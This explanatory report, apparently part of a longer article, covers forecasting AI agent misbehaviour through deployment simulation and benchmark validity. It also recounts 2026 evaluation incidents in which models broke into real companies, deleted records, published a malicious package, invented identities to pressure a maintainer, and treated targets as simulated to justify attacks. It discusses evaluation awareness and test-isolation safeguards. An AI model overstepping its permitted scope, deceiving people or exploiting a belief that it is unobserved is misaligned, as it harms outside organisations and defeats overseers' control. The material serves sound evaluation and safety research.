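### Whether the model notices

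The model has little reason to suspect a test in a ChatGPT replay, because everything it reads comes from a real conversation. The researchers checked this by asking a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to judge whether GPT-5.2's conversations were tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from ordinary test suites as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

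The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for passages about how it was being graded or monitored. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs from tests of misaligned behaviour. The rates in simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates, both for these passages and for explicit statements that the model was being tested for alignment.

These results are for chat. In a replayed coding run, emulated tool replies could still reveal to the model that the run isn't real. The last two measures also miss any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

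### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 continue 100,000 of them. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. 63.9% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

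That result is better than one might expect, given that the conversations are two to three years old, about two-thirds of them contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

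The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, so it may depend on how they averaged or on a few extreme cases. It is plausible that forecasts would be worse for these behaviours, though, because WildChat contains hardly any agents. A shop vendor without its own records would find little in WildChat about deleting orders.

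An outsider also can't read the model's private reasoning, which the graders used to recognise dishonesty. Without it, the average error for misalignment categories on WildChat rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

### The rarest failures

The researchers state plainly that the method can't find very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a sample of 1 million contains it is

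$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need to test about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it, by the rule of three. A developer who tested one million and saw the failure once would probably estimate a rate of one in a million, which is ten times too high. OpenAI estimates that, with the samples in these experiments, the method can measure rates down to about one in 200,000 messages.

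The shop's vendor has a target of one deletion in 100,000 runs, so it has to look for one action in 100 million that causes a deletion. A replay of 1 million randomly chosen actions would have a 1% chance of including that action.

The vendor can improve the odds of seeing a deletion by replaying moments known to be dangerous and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in stratified sampling. Suppose every deletion follows a disk warning, and one shop in 50 gets a warning during the ten weeks. Records from 100,000 shops then contain 2,000 warnings, and the agent responds to about one warning in 2,000 with a deletion. Replaying each warning three times would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. This sample would miss any deletions that happen during routine price updates.

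### What old records cannot contain

More records don't help with situations that have never occurred. If the new shop agent can also negotiate with suppliers, no prefix from its predecessor's records ends with a supplier's counter-offer. Owners who trust the new agent more may also give it jobs they used to do themselves, which the records won't include either. The researchers warn that their results come from successive models in one series, so they don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

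Replay can also miss mistakes that a new agent would make early in a long job. When the new agent takes over a recorded run in week seven, it reads the old agent's notes. The replay therefore doesn't show whether the new agent would have been more likely to write in week one that orders without a customer name are tests. The preliminary experiments with several turns do little to resolve this problem, because they were meant to improve forecasts for ChatGPT, where a response seldom depends on what the model wrote six weeks earlier.

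A gradual release can fill part of this gap. The vendor could install the new agent in a few hundred shops, with a fixed check on every deletion, and use the records from those shops as prefixes for a larger simulation. OpenAI did something similar when it included runs from the early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The first shops are still exposed to any failures that the earlier tests missed.

Developers can compare a simulated device with the real one before anyone relies on the product, as the firmware researchers did with physical boards. But the habits of 100,000 shop owners are much harder to reproduce in a laboratory than a circuit board is.

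### What a good check would report

A test's predictive validity is how well its results predict behaviour outside the test. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose judging agents by how well their ranking carries over to new conditions, instead of by their average score. They measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

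The main example is a 149-team competition for agents that maintain industrial equipment. The correlation between the public ranking and the ranking on hidden tasks was 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 among 13 teams in the execution track. With so few teams, the true correlation in the execution track could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the result suggests that public rankings may be unreliable there but doesn't establish it.

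Patel and colleagues suggest three trials of increasing difficulty: holding back some scenarios of the same kind, holding back a whole type of equipment, and rewording the requests without changing their meaning. In one study they cite, an agent passed 84% of its tasks on bearings but 43% on motors, and its success rate fell from 81% to 49% when the requests were vaguely worded. The shop's vendor could likewise hold back a type of shop, for example by ranking several agents on clothing shops and checking whether the ranking holds for grocers.

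All three trials still take place inside the benchmark. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data connecting their rankings with results after deployment, such as how often operators override an agent. Sheahan and Carroll made this kind of comparison for chatbots in their work on WildChat, ranking five models by how often each misbehaved in simulation and, separately, in real use. The average correlation over 18 categories was 0.57, which is clearly better than chance but well short of reliable.

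Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, the tool whose auditor model invents extreme situations. The two tests agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs among 11 models. WildChat agreed much less with real use, so two tests can agree with each other without either matching deployment as closely. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mainly reflect a model's general quality.

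A correct ranking would help the shop's operator choose an agent, but would not show whether even the best one is safe enough to install. For that, a check has to include the predicted rate of each failure with its margin of error, the date the developer finalized the prediction, and the number of failures counted afterwards. It should also compare the simulation's error with that of the simplest forecast, which is that nothing changes. Without that comparison, the median error of 1.5 for GPT-5.4 would look like a clear success.

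The real-world count also needs a measure that doesn't depend on the grader used for the forecast. Patel and colleagues recommend using a fixed program for at least part of the scoring, and cite a study in which a language model judged less consistently than human experts. In deployment simulation, the same model grades both the simulated and the real responses, so its mistakes can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose a behaviour doubles from 5 to 10 cases per 100,000 responses, the simulation predicts no change, and the grader wrongly flags another 50 harmless responses per 100,000 both times. The forecast is then 55 and the measured rate 60, an apparent error of 9%, although the behaviour is really twice as common as the simulation predicted. A short program that counts the shop's missing orders would avoid this problem.

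## Case reports of tests that reached real systems

Many simulator errors would disappear if the tester connected the agent to real services. The shop agent would get real replies from the courier and customers, but a wrong refund would cost real money, and the agent couldn't take back a message it had sent to the wrong person. In several tests in 2026, agents reached real companies and people, sometimes by accident and sometimes because the testers had deliberately left the internet connection open.

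The cases below come from tests of hacking ability. In the usual format, called capture the flag, the agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice computer to retrieve hidden text. Developers run these tests before release to find out how much damage someone could do by misusing the model, so they often switch off the filters that block hacking in the released product.

### Three companies outside the exercise

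In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment.

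| Model | Runs | What it did | What it concluded about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's systems | Simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Simulated at first, later real |

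Opus 4.7 also deleted records, which is what the shop's operator fears. Only the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as these.

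### What the models concluded about their targets

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew that judgement in the later assessment, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic later showed each tool reply from the run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding history. The copies judged that 79% of the replies came from a real system. During the run, the model clearly interpreted the evidence this way at only 1%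 of its steps.

Anthropic also restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package, and edited what the model had seen. When Anthropic added signs of a real system, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45%, as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. The model's stated belief therefore doesn't explain its behaviour very well. However, these continuations were only a few steps long, and another Claude model supplied the tool replies.

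The other two models differed from Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. The research model tested whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it had a replica of the whole internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's replays, so it may have stopped by luck.

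These cases complicate the earlier results on evaluation awareness, in which models behaved better when they recognised a test. In a hacking exercise, a model that concludes everything is simulated can take this as permission to attack, so a recognisable simulation could make an agent look more dangerous than it is.

Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way, so the experiment can't show whether the newer models would avoid harming a target they believed to be real. Anthropic also warns that the auditor model running the scenario was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and that nobody knows how often a deployed agent faces a task it can't complete by permitted means.

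### Two British tests, one live and one simulated

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in late July 2026. In 10 of those runs, the agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total.

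Most of them were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second independent tester reported similar cases on the day AISI published its findings.

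AISI isn't certain when the agents understood that their targets were real, and describes its evidence as mixed. Some prompts contained an error that led agents to think the task had no permitted solution. This error may have pushed agents towards forbidden solutions, but some went beyond their task even with correct instructions.

In September AISI published a simulated test of similar behaviour, namely supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that the software maintainers it targeted were simulated too.

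| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People and software outside the exercise | Real | Simulated |
| What AISI looked for | Any action beyond the permitted scope | Unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity |
| Result | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs (21%); GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 (3%); five others: 0 of 44 | More frequent with GPT-6 Astra than with earlier OpenAI models |

The two tests can't show whether agents misbehave more often in simulation than on the live internet. The agents had different tasks, and the July count included any action beyond the permitted scope, not only supply-chain attacks. A simulated maintainer may be easier to fool than a real one, just as simulated customers are easier to serve. The July result for GPT-5.6 Sol is also too imprecise for a comparison, because one failure in 35 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 15%.

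The September comparison of Astra with earlier OpenAI models is fairer because it comes from a single evaluation, but the models' ranking can change with the scenario. OpenAI built its own test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted targets when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

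The July runs were also not independent, so the usual margins of error are too narrow for them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Resetting a simulator between runs would remove anything an earlier agent left behind, but testers cannot reset the internet.

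### What isolation protects and what it costs

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises Australian organisations on cyber security, recommended in July that operators isolate agents and strictly control how they interact with other systems. In November it published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for testers that applies when an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or when the tester has weakened the model's safeguards. ASD advises testers to work out beforehand how the agent could misuse its access, to limit its permissions, to give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

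ASD warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards, and Anthropic's replays support this. Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time when it had just read a reminder of the permitted targets, but it stopped only 40% of the time when it had taken three further steps since the reminder. A working network block doesn't weaken in this way as the model takes more steps. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that their connection was open, so testers should check the isolation before the first run and watch the connections during the test.

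How much realism a test loses through isolation depends on where the feared failure would happen. The shop agent would delete the orders in the operator's own database. An isolated copy can reproduce that database in full, and the agent can have the same power to delete there as in the real job. ASD's advice to limit permissions needs some care, because if the tester removes the permission to delete orders, the test can't show whether the agent would use it. The tester should restrict what the agent can reach outside the copy and leave its permissions inside as they would be in deployment.

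Isolation has greater drawbacks when the failure involves other people. To find out whether the agent would deceive a courier or pressure a customer, an operator has to simulate those people, which introduces errors. Short-lived credentials can also distort a long run. If the agent's access to the payment service expires every day of a ten-week test but not in the real shop, the agent faces a fault that it wouldn't face in the shop, and may react to that instead.

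A test environment can also allow limited outside access. OpenAI's simulator for coding agents, for example, had read-only access to outside services. AISI is building controls that allow some connections and block others, and it now requires a specific reason for any internet access. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds against its risks.

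A live test is a poor way to measure how often a rare and irreversible failure happens. A precise estimate needs about 100 failures. Producing them in a simulator takes only computing time, but in a live test of the shop agent, 100 real shops would lose their orders. Even a test of 300,000 live runs, the number the vendor needs for its upper bound, would destroy three shops' records on average if the true rate were one in 100,000. Live connections are more useful for checking the simulator on harmless actions, such as looking up a delivery date.

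### From a case to a rate

A documented case, like a single failed run in a simulator, proves that a failure can happen. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same point about abilities: a system that completes a task certainly has the ability to do it, but it is unclear how far this carries over to other settings. Since AISI's 2026 report, it has been hard to doubt that an agent would deceive a stranger to finish a task without being told to, at least when the agent lacks its usual filters and the task is very difficult.

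Calculating a rate from such cases requires the number of comparable runs, which testers rarely publish. Anthropic's figures show how much the rate depends on which runs are counted. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven runs out of 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower for nearly the same set of incidents. To estimate the probability that Claude attacks a real company when it has the chance, Anthropic would instead have to count only the runs with an open connection and a similarly difficult task. Most of the 481 million transcripts don't meet those conditions, since they include training runs and tests unrelated to hacking.

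The number of failures is uncertain as well. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and the two organisations it reached hadn't noticed theirs. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on AI, cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Developers that search their records thoroughly will report more cases than those that don't, so a company with no disclosures may not have looked.

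AISI published the number of runs, but there were too few to rule out a high violation rate in the five models with no recorded violations. Those models had 44 runs in total, or about nine each, and nine runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 28%.
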